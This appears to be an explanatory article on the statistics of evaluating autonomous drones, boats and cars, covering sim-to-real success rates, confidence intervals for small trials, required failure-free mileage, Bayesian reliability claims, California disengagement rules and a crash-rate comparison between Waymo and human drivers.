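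The calculation uses fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can partly belong to several categories. In the take-off test, one crash counts as "low" to a degree of 0.2 and "medium" to a degree of 0.5. Rules then turn the categories into one of five grades from "very bad" to "very good". A drone with few crashes, few rollovers and a high completion rate gets "very good" for mission complexity. Another set of rules combines mission complexity with the other parts.

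These rules can give very different drones the same result. In the take-off test, the environmental score depends on how steeply the platform tilts and how close the obstructions are. A drone that takes off reliably from a level, open platform has a high mission score and a low environmental score, which combine to "medium". A drone that keeps crashing on a steep, cramped platform also gets "medium", because its mission score is low and its environmental score is high.

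The take-off score also leaves out human independence, because operators flew all the drones entirely by remote control. Three of the seven drones in the example still scored a perfect 1.0, so the score seems to have little to do with autonomy.

The handbook loses more information when it multiplies the task scores together, with equal weights, to predict performance on a whole mission. The calculation skips any test a drone did not take. Drone F comes first with 0.95, based only on take-off (0.99) and landing (0.91). Drone B took all six tests and scored 1.0 on take-off, landing, corridors and openings, but 0.5 on endurance and 0.76 on searching a room. Its overall score is 0.85, even though it beat drone F on both tests that drone F took. The handbook acknowledges that the data would ideally have no gaps. A buyer could avoid the problem by comparing the drones task by task, much as the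 benchmarking report does when it names the best drones for each method.

### The same task in simulation and in flight

In *AvoidBench*, Yu, de Croon and De Wagter (2023) tested obstacle avoidance on three real courses, with 20 trials on each. They scanned each course with lidar and calculated its traversability, which is the average distance a drone could fly in a straight line before hitting something, divided by the drone's width. They then compared the real flights with simulated ones on maps of similar traversability.

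The success rate was always higher in simulation than in real flight. Yu and colleagues chart the difference but do not give figures for it. Any figure would be uncertain, because a drone that succeeds in 16 of 20 real flights could have a true success rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

A longer flight also gives a drone more chances to crash. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues use a contrast factor:

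Contrast factor = (real distance × ln simulated success rate) ÷ (simulated distance × ln real success rate)

Suppose a drone succeeds in 90% of simulated flights of 20 m and 81% of real flights of 40 m. Since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the risk per metre is the same and the factor is 1. If the real flights had also been 20 m long, with the same 81% success rate, the factor would be 0.5, meaning that flying was about half as risky in simulation as in reality. The factor was close to 1 on the two harder courses but not on the easiest. Differences in distance may therefore explain part of the gap, provided the risk per metre is constant along the flight.

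*FlightDiffusion* (2025), a paper on training drones with generated video, reports a closer match between simulation and reality. The researchers ran nine manoeuvres, including landing and flying through a tunnel, 20 times each in simulation and in reality. Success averaged 62.8% in simulation and 61.7% in reality. They found no significant difference (p = 0.758) and call the two "statistically equivalent".

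That goes too far, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The paper's figures give a 95% confidence interval for the average difference of about −7 to +9 percentage points. With 20 runs on each side, the margin for any single manoeuvre is roughly 30 points either way. The paper's analysis of variance should give the same p-value, but it reports 0.541. Neither value is close to significant. The average gap was probably modest, but a developer could not use the simulated result for one manoeuvre as a precise forecast.

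A success rate can also improve while flights become more dangerous. *AutoFly* (2026) tested a drone that flies to a target using a model trained on images and language. With only real training data, the drone reached the target in 10% of indoor flights, collided in 40%, and did neither in the other half. After the researchers added 5,000 simulated examples for every 1,000 real ones, the success rate rose to 25%, but the collision rate rose to 65%. With 10,000 simulated examples, the success rate was 60% and the collision rate was 30%.

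### What 17 flights can show

In October 2026, Ou, Lopez and colleagues tested a 56-gram drone trained entirely in simulation to avoid obstacles (*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*). The drone carries an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness. To save time, the simulator generates these signals from objects' edges and leaves out most surface texture.

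The team first tested the drone in a more realistic simulator, with a new layout for every flight. The drone reached its goal in 25 of 30 plain rooms and 21 of 30 rooms with more visual detail. The simulator did not fully reproduce what the drone's camera would see in real flight, where 66% of its pixels were active in each frame, compared with 25% in the plain simulated rooms and 54% in the detailed ones.

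The real drone then flew three indoor courses of increasing difficulty. A flight counted as a success only if the drone reached its goal without touching an obstacle. It succeeded in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights.

Five out of five looks perfect, but a mediocre drone could also achieve it by luck. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which the chance of five straight successes falls to 2.5%:

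p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.48

The result on the first course is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. The table gives intervals calculated the same way for all three courses and some larger tests.

| Test | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| First course | 5 of 5 | 48%–100% |
| Second course | 5 of 6 | 36%–99.6% |
| Third course | 4 of 6 | 22%–96% |
| All three courses | 14 of 17 | 57%–96% |
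| Plain simulated rooms | 25 of 30 | 65%–94% |
| Detailed simulated rooms | 21 of 30 | 51%–85% |
| *OmniRisk*, foam basketball outdoors | 41 of 50 | 69%–91% |

Ou and colleagues report an average success rate of 82%, which is the pooled 14 of 17. Pooling narrows the interval, but the calculation assumes that the drone has the same chance of success on every flight, which is unlikely because the researchers made the courses progressively harder. The pooled rate also depends on how many flights they made on each course. If the true rates were 95%, 80% and 60%, the expected pooled rate would be 77% with the study's mix of flights. For the same drone, it would be 86% if the team had flown 20 times on the easiest course.

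The 17 flights also cover only three arrangements of obstacles, so the 57% to 96% interval understates the uncertainty for new rooms.

The small number of flights also makes it hard to rank the courses. Ou and colleagues point out that the courses ranked in the same order by success rate in simulation and in reality. But if the first and third courses were equally difficult and two of the 11 flights on them failed, both failures would fall on the third course 27% of the time by chance.

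More flights make the estimated success rate more precise, but pooling flights from different settings can hide where a drone fails. In *AsterNav* (2026), a drone that navigates in darkness succeeded in 43 of 45 real flights, for an interval of about 85% to 99.5%. Both failures came indoors, but the total also includes less cluttered outdoor scenes, where the drone avoided every obstacle. The high-speed test had only five flights, half as many as Li and colleagues simulated for each combination of planner, scenario and airframe.

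Some claims about transfer from simulation to reality rest on even less evidence. *ClearNav* (2026) reports 97.1% success in simulation. It concludes that its flight software transferred successfully because the real drone passed two obstacles and reached its goal, while a separately trained baseline policy grazed the surrounding nets or crashed into them. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate above 2.5%.

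### Distance between interventions off-road

Off-road vehicles have to assess the ground as well as avoid obstacles. Herman (1993), in *ARPA/NIST Workshop on Performance Evaluation of Unmanned Ground Vehicle Technologies*, lists four properties that determine whether a vehicle can cross a patch of terrain: its shape, its material, the material's density and what lies beneath the surface. Range sensors measure shape but usually cannot distinguish materials. Tall grass and a low wall can therefore produce similar readings, although a vehicle can drive through only the grass. A pool of water hides both its depth and any mud at the bottom.

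A common measure for long drives is:

Distance between interventions = autonomous distance ÷ number of times a person had to take over

If a vehicle drives 40 km with eight interventions, it averages 5 km per intervention. Assuming interventions occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that average is about 2.5 to 12 km.

The average also depends on the route. Suppose the vehicle covered 30 km on dirt tracks with two interventions and 10 km through tall grass with six. It averaged 15 km between interventions on the tracks, 1.7 km in the grass and 5 km overall. At the same rates, driving 20 km on each would have required about 13 interventions and lowered the overall average to 3 km. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of terrain, along with the speed, since a slower vehicle gives its safety operator more time to see whether an intervention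 is needed.

The operator's judgement also affects the count. A nervous operator may take over before a ditch that the vehicle would have avoided, when a relaxed one would let it continue. Disengagement reports from developers of autonomous road vehicles have the same weakness. Herman suggests comparing a vehicle with a human doing the same task under the same conditions, or with an earlier version of the system. Either comparison would help distinguish a difficult course from a poor vehicle, especially if the same operators supervised both runs.

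### Following the rules at sea

An autonomous boat has to follow the international collision regulations as well as avoid collisions. Under these rules, two power-driven vessels meeting head-on should both turn to starboard. When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side has to give way, and the other should normally hold its course and speed. An autonomous boat that turns the wrong way may still miss the other vessel, but that vessel's crew can no longer predict what the boat will do.

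Testers can stage such encounters with a second boat and count how often the autonomous one follows the rules. Suppose it complies in 18 of 20 encounters, a rate of 90% with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If both failures came in the three encounters where it should have held its course, it complied in only one of those three. A cautious boat could easily have this fault, because turning away early looks safe if the tester measures only the distance between the vessels.

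Compliance is also hard to score because the regulations require judgement. A vessel has to act in ample time, and its change of course should be large enough for the other crew to notice. One tester might accept a 15-degree turn at 500 m, while another requires 30 degrees at 1 km. Anyone publishing a compliance rate therefore needs to state these thresholds and the closest distance in each encounter.

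Sea trials test whether the boat can recognise an encounter with another vessel. Waves can hide a small vessel from the camera and produce false radar echoes, and wind and current push the boat off its planned path. Testers can't control the waves, so they have to record the sea state and wait for rougher weather. Trials on a calm lake are useful for checking whether the boat follows the collision-avoidance rules, but they test its perception and control only in easy conditions.

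### Competitions

In most robot competitions, several systems attempt the same task under the same rules, which usually doesn't happen in developers' own trials. These competitions reward success, whereas entrants in the UAV Testing Competition try to make one drone fail.

The best-known off-road example is the 2005 Grand Challenge, a 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Five of the 23 starters finished. The organisers released the route only two hours before the start, which made it difficult to tune a vehicle to the course. But each vehicle had only one run, so finishing was weak evidence that it would finish again.

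If teams can practise on the course, a good result may show only that the vehicle has learned that course. Counting only the best of several attempts inflates the results further. A vehicle that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that tried to limit such tuning. Teams wrote software to fly a small drone through a series of gates. In the harder levels, the organisers moved the gates and obstacles, and the software received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it. But the software could learn between attempts, and the organisers scored safety and flight time only on the last attempt at each level. In the real flights, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the contest hardly tested perception.

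The organisers ran each finalist's software ten times in simulation and ten times on a real drone. Team Ekuflie had won the two hardest simulated levels, and its own simulations of the hardest level took 10 to 11.5 seconds. On the real drone, its flights took about 21 seconds. The team thought this was most likely because its calculations and the radio link were too slow for the controller to keep up. The simulated contest had no strict limit on computing time, so it did not penalise slow calculations. Team H² came first for safety and flight time on the real drone, though it never had in simulation.

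| Team | Safety and flight time, four simulated levels | Safety and flight time, real drone | Data and computing efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² | 30 | 20 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekuflie | 60 | 5 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC | 50 | 10 | 25 | 85 |

H² won overall because the organisers gave as many points for efficiency as for safety and flight time. On safety and flight time alone, across all five levels, it would have come last of the three finalists, with 50 points to Ekuflie's 65 and USTC's 60.

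## How much failure-free operation proves

The method that turned ten successful doorway flights into a confidence level also works for miles. If failures occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

P(no failures) = exp(−r × n)

For 95% confidence, a tester needs a distance so long that a vehicle with exactly this rate would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Setting exp(−rn) to 0.05 gives:

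n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

3,000 failure-free miles support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 miles, and 3,000 failure-free drone deliveries support a claim that the probability of failure per delivery is below 1 in 1,000.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table shows that the required mileage is higher for harder questions and lower for more frequent events.

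| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than this, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

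The distance required depends on the chosen confidence level. For 50% confidence, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, while 99% would take 422 million. Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. ISO 21448 uses the same formula in an example about automatic emergency braking, where unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by people. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the example uses 67% confidence. It calculates that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance, but the formula gives about 4.2.

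In a test at the 95% confidence level, a car less safe than claimed has at most a 5% chance of passing, but a car safer than claimed can still be likely to fail. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering the required 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, a car would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

### When failures occur

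If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When k failures are observed, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from the value that gives a 2.5% chance of seeing k or more to the value that gives a 2.5% chance of seeing k or fewer. Dividing both limits by the distance gives the interval for the rate. For example, two deaths in 400 million miles give an interval of 0.24 to 7.2 expected deaths, or 0.06 to 1.8 per 100 million miles.

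To show only that the rate is below a limit, the tester can put the whole 5% at the upper end.

| Deaths observed | 95% interval for the expected number | One-sided 95% upper limit | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–3.7 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 0.24–7.2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 5 | 1.6–11.7 | 10.5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 4.8–18.4 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

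These distances are valid only if the tester fixes the distance and the permitted number of deaths in advance. Suppose a team plans to drive 275 million miles, records one death, and then continues to 435 million because a test of that length permits one death. A car exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues discuss sequential tests, which allow repeated checks without this problem. These tests can reduce the distance needed when several failures occur, but they hardly reduce the minimum distance. To finish in less than the failure-free distance at 99% confidence, the tester would have to accept at least about a 92% chance of rejecting a car that meets the stricter standard.

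Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes longer still. The third row of the first table uses this formula:

Miles = car's rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (human rate − car's rate))²

At 95% confidence, a test needs 11 billion miles to give a truly better car an 80% chance of passing. With 5 billion miles, that chance falls to 50%. The required distance grows with the inverse square of the difference between the car's rate and the human rate, and a car only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

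*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their mileage estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a test based on the upper confidence limit for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is right about cars much safer than human drivers. For a car with a tenth of the human death rate, the formula above gives only 70 million miles, and even with no deaths, that distance cannot show a rate below 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the exact limits, the tester could instead drive 435 million miles and allow one death, and such a car would have a 92% chance of passing that test. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution, and it matters little for the 11 billion, because the car would cause about 99 deaths over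 that distance.

The human rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that US deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and that counting unreported crashes may raise the crash rate from 190 to 382 over the same distance. Accounting for this uncertainty would increase all the distances needed for comparisons with human drivers.

### What the calculation assumes

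The failure-free formula assumes a constant failure rate, independent miles, unchanged software, and future conditions like those in the test.

A vehicle's failure rate varies from road to road. The formula can still give a valid limit for the average rate if the test has the same mix of conditions as later use. The average changes when the mix does, as with the off-road vehicle that drove on tracks and through tall grass. A company might, for example, expand to a city with more snow. Other road users may also change their behavior, such as cutting in more often once they learn that a driverless car will always brake.

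Failures are not independent when one cause affects many cars. If a faulty map update always made ten cars crash at the same place, crashes would come in groups of ten. The chance of no crashes in n miles would be exp(−rn ÷ 10), so the required distance would be 30 ÷ r. For the death rate of human drivers, that is 2.75 billion miles instead of 275 million. A thousand cars driving 1,000 miles each in the same week therefore provide less evidence than a million miles spread over different places and seasons.

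### Estimating each situation separately

Evaluators can handle a varying failure rate by estimating it separately for each set of conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations such as "rain at night" and updates the estimate for each one with new results. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits a result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If there is an 80% probability that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain estimate and 0.2 to the dry one.

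Herd and colleagues tested the method on a camera detector and 10,000 labelled road images. The pedestrian estimates start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter only when there are few observations.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
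| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

They treat the fog result mainly as a case of too little data. However, the 95% interval for detecting 5 of 22 people is about 8% to 45%, so recall in fog is very likely below the daytime figure, unless many of the 22 people appeared in the same few images. More data would give a more precise estimate of recall in fog, but a developer already has good reason to restrict the detector's use there.

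CUBICS can also combine the situations, weighted by how often each occurs. The combined recall for pedestrians is still 65.3%, but the method's uncertainty value is 21 times as high as for the pooled results. This value is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, so the combined estimate is about as precise as one based on 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The margin of error grows from about 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points either way.

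Estimating each situation separately requires a lot of data. Ten conditions with three possible values each would create 59,049 situations, most with few or no observations. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, and the resulting estimate of 33% comes mostly from the imaginary results. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the combined estimate leaves out situations nobody has defined.

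### Beliefs an assessor can defend

Developers usually know something about a vehicle before its road test. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. With a flat prior, the vehicle must drive the familiar 3 ÷ r miles without failure. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice when people have no particular knowledge, puts more weight on failure rates near zero and lowers the requirement to 1.92 ÷ r. That would cut 275 million miles to 176 million without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

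In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, for example that they are 90% sure the system meets its design target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the reliability claim.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply CBI to a monitor that detects unsafe driving. The design target is a failure probability of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor meets it, and the claim needs 95% confidence. After n decisions without a failure, the lowest justified confidence is:

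Confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ ÷ (a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ)

Here a is the prior confidence, t is the target, and b is the claimed limit on the failure probability. The formula combines two pessimistic assumptions. If the monitor meets its target, it only just meets it, which makes a failure-free record as unlikely as possible. If the claim is false, the true failure probability is only just above the limit, which makes the false claim hardest to detect.

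Take a claimed limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, a hundred times the target. The number of failure-free decisions needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the monitor meets its target | Failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 75% | 171 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

At 50%, the result is almost the same as the 275 million from the basic formula. At 90%, it is a quarter of that, and at 95% the assessor needs no operating evidence. The method is conservative about everything except the stated belief, so an assessor has to justify the 90% with evidence such as independent tests and experience with similar systems.

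The gap between the target and the claim also matters. If the assessor were 90% sure only of the claim itself, t and b would be equal. Confidence would then stay at 90% however long the monitor ran without a failure, because in the worst case a monitor just inside the limit and one just outside it would produce almost identical records.

Salako and Muhammad also tested what happens if the assessor doubts that decisions are independent. In their example, confidence first rises with the number of failure-free decisions but eventually falls towards zero, because an extremely long run without a failure may mean that the monitor has operated only in one easy set of conditions. Even an unreliable monitor could have a perfect record in those conditions.

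### What an operating log leaves out

The August 2026 study is mainly about missing detail in records of failures. A log may show that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it.

This missing detail makes no difference to the conclusion until a failure occurs, but it can then make a very large one. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further failure-free decisions would restore confidence to 95%. In one case, the monitor had made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before failing. An assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignored the type.

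Ignoring the type of failure can make the conclusion more optimistic. An assessor who knows that the monitor missed a danger has to consider that a monitor meeting its target might almost never make this error. If so, a single miss is strong evidence that the monitor is worse than its target. Counting it only as "one failure" averages over both types of failure and hides this possibility.

The thousandfold difference depends on the assessor's assumption that each type of error has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two types combined, a good monitor might never make one of the two errors, and no amount of later success could restore confidence. This mainly shows that the combined minimum is too weak an assumption to be useful, since hardly any real classifier makes only one kind of error. Salako and Muhammad recommend that assessors who do not know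 which types of error occurred calculate the result for every possible combination (for two failures, two misses, two unnecessary interventions, or one of each) and use the lowest.

The study's examples count decisions without converting them into miles or crashes. The study also assumes that any failure types in the log are correct, so it does not cover mislabelled failures.

### The risk that remains after scenario tests

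Because the required mileage is so large, developers rely heavily on scenario tests. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that current practice cannot establish when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether scenario tests improve safety more than ordinary driving does, or how the simulator's accuracy affects the result.

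The pass rate on a catalogue of test scenarios is not the failure rate on the road, so one proposal is to measure the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario, with each scenario as likely as it is in ordinary driving. The two methods can also be compared by how much risk remains after testers find and repair a fault, and neither is always better. Suppose a catalogue has 100 kinds of scenario, testers run each ten times, and a single fault makes the car fail in 10% of cases of one kind. These tests have a 65% chance of revealing the fault. If that kind of scenario makes up 0.1% of ordinary driving, 1,000 random scenarios would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If that kind makes up 20%, they would almost certainly reveal it.

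Repairing the second fault would also prevent 200 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test that finds many such faults may look productive but barely improve reliability.

In their simulator example, there are 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the confidence is only 83%. After an improvement, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the requirement. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with an interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.

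That narrow interval applies only to the simulator's rate, which the check allowed to differ from the road rate by up to two percentage points. That is about 14 times the interval's margin, so the road rate could be below 1% or close to 5%. The check would be even weaker for rare failures, because a small road sample would probably contain none, and a simulator that never produced any would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers therefore need other evidence of the simulator's accuracy, such as the quality of its physical models.

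### After a software update

Few fleets will drive 275 million miles on the same software. If a fleet drives 1 million miles a week and gets a new version every four weeks, each version covers only 4 million miles. Driving those miles without a failure supports an upper limit of 75 failures per 100 million miles, which is about the rate of reported injuries for human drivers but almost 70 times their death rate. The limit for a new version therefore depends heavily on how much the miles driven on earlier versions count as evidence, and researchers disagree about that.

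The strictest approach is to start accumulating failure-free operation again after the system changes. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change can alter a system's behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. This is reasonable for a retrained perception model, since Yan and colleagues found that equally accurate image classifiers often disagreed.

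Other researchers keep some of the evidence from the old version by arguing that the new one is probably no worse, and Salako and Muhammad cite several extensions of CBI that do this. In the simplest case, the assessor adds the doubts together. An assessor who is 95% sure that the old version met the limit, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, has at most 5% plus 10% doubt, and so can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. Reaching 95% would require stronger evidence for both beliefs or new miles with the new version. Developers can also release the update to a few cars first and use those cars' failure-free operation to justify a gradual expansion.

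A third option is to treat successive versions as a trend. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures recorded as developers find and repair faults, and researchers have applied them to disengagement records. A curve fitted to many small improvements cannot predict an update that makes the car worse. Zhao and colleagues caution that these models can produce seriously wrong predictions and are especially problematic for very reliable software.

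Adding the old and new results is riskier. Herd and colleagues note that CUBICS never reduces the weight of old evidence. If an old detector found 9,900 of 10,000 pedestrians and its replacement finds 90 of 100, the combined recall is still 98.9%, even though the new detector misses pedestrians at ten times the old rate.

It may be more useful for testers to estimate separately how often a dangerous situation occurs on the road and how likely the system is to fail in it. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method, also included in ISO 21448, that does this and then multiplies the two estimates, as in the failure rate for a scenario catalogue.

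Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once every 10,000 miles, and the detector must miss fewer than one such pedestrian per 10 million miles. That means it must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000. Recording 3,000 of these encounters takes about 30 million miles, the same distance the basic formula requires. But after an update, the developer can run the new detector on the old recordings instead of driving those miles again.

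Even then, the old recordings have to represent what the new system will encounter. A different camera would make them less suitable. A planner that drives faster past parked cars would change what the sensors record and how early the detector has to find the pedestrian. The method therefore works better for an updated detector than for a planner, because the planner's decisions affect which situations the car gets into.

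## Crash and intervention records of vehicles in service

Vehicles in service provide the mileage and numbers of failures used in the formulas above. Evaluators must still decide which events qualify as failures and what to compare them with, and these choices can change the result more than another hundred million miles of data would.

### Disengagements

For years, the most widely quoted figures came from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, companies had to report any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Outsiders often ranked the companies by test miles per disengagement.

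Suppose a car meets 20 awkward situations in 10,000 miles, and two of them would end in a crash if nobody took over. Cautious test drivers take over in all 20, so the car averages 500 miles per disengagement. More relaxed drivers take over in only five, including the two dangerous ones, and the average rises to 2,000 miles, even though the car would have crashed just as often on its own. An easier route also raises the average, as in the off-road example. A company could raise it too by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

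The DMV dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists hard braking, immobilized vehicles, collisions and miles travelled among the reporting requirements. A company's duties depend on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

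The new measure should exclude many harmless takeovers, but companies still have to judge which takeovers followed a system failure. It may also miss some dangerous ones, because if a planner misjudges a gap while every component works as designed, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The immobilization reports apply only to driverless vehicles, which have no test driver to disengage them. They should cover many cases like the cars that got stuck during the San Francisco power cut.

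### Which crashes count

Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, this requirement covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes about $1,000 of damage, and they often fail to report even those crashes. Comparing a robotaxi company's federally reported crashes per mile with police statistics therefore makes its robotaxis look worse than they are.

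Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to correct for this in *Rise of the machines* by reading the reports. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, and published the study as a preprint in July. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed several records for one crash, so these covered only 977 incidents. They removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. They also removed two that were described in too little detail to classify, which left 736.

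For each remaining crash, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases on which they still differed.

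They classified 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as "maybe" and 577 as not reportable. Counting every "maybe" as reportable gives 159, or 22%. This low share is plausible because 429 of the 736 vehicles were standing still before the crash, and the reports included very light contacts. In Waymo's own data through June 2026, 41% of the reported collisions between vehicles or with objects changed no vehicle's speed by 1 mph or more.

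As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the remaining 577. They conclude that fewer crashes than they counted may have reached the police. But together, these percentages represent about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. This weakens the claim that the count is conservative. It doesn't prove that the count is too low, because some officers may have attended without filing a report, or because a driverless car attracted attention.

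### 64 crashes in 50 million miles

The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or no mileage. Of the 159 crashes, Waymo vehicles had 89, of which 64 were in driverless operation. Waymo reported 49.957 million driverless miles for the period, which gives:

Waymo's rate = 64 ÷ 49.957 ≈ 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. The 95% Poisson interval for Waymo's 64 crashes is 49.3 to 81.7, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. The sampling error in the human rate is negligible because the rate is based on so many crashes. Waymo's rate was therefore between 60% and 76% lower, if the researchers classified the crashes correctly.

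The classification has a much larger effect. After the exclusions, the data contain 372 Waymo crashes with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| The above, plus 16% of the rest | 113 | 2.26 | 44% lower |
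| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The third row shows the result if police involvement was as common in Waymo's excluded crashes as in the whole sample, and if every such crash belonged in the count. Waymo still does clearly better than human drivers. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had misclassified 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

The results also differ by city. The intervals in this table cover only the uncertainty from the number of Waymo crashes.

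| City | Crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The preprint gives the Austin difference as 3%, and IIHS's press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives it as 4%. The unrounded figure is 3.6%, but it means very little because it compares Waymo's two crashes with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

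Phoenix contributes more than half of the Waymo miles and has the largest difference. Part of that difference may come from Arizona's reporting threshold, which was $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, because a lower threshold raises the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for this in their main results, but they ran a sensitivity analysis. In the other three cities together, Waymo had 33 crashes where human drivers would have had about 61. This 46% reduction is smaller but still statistically clear.

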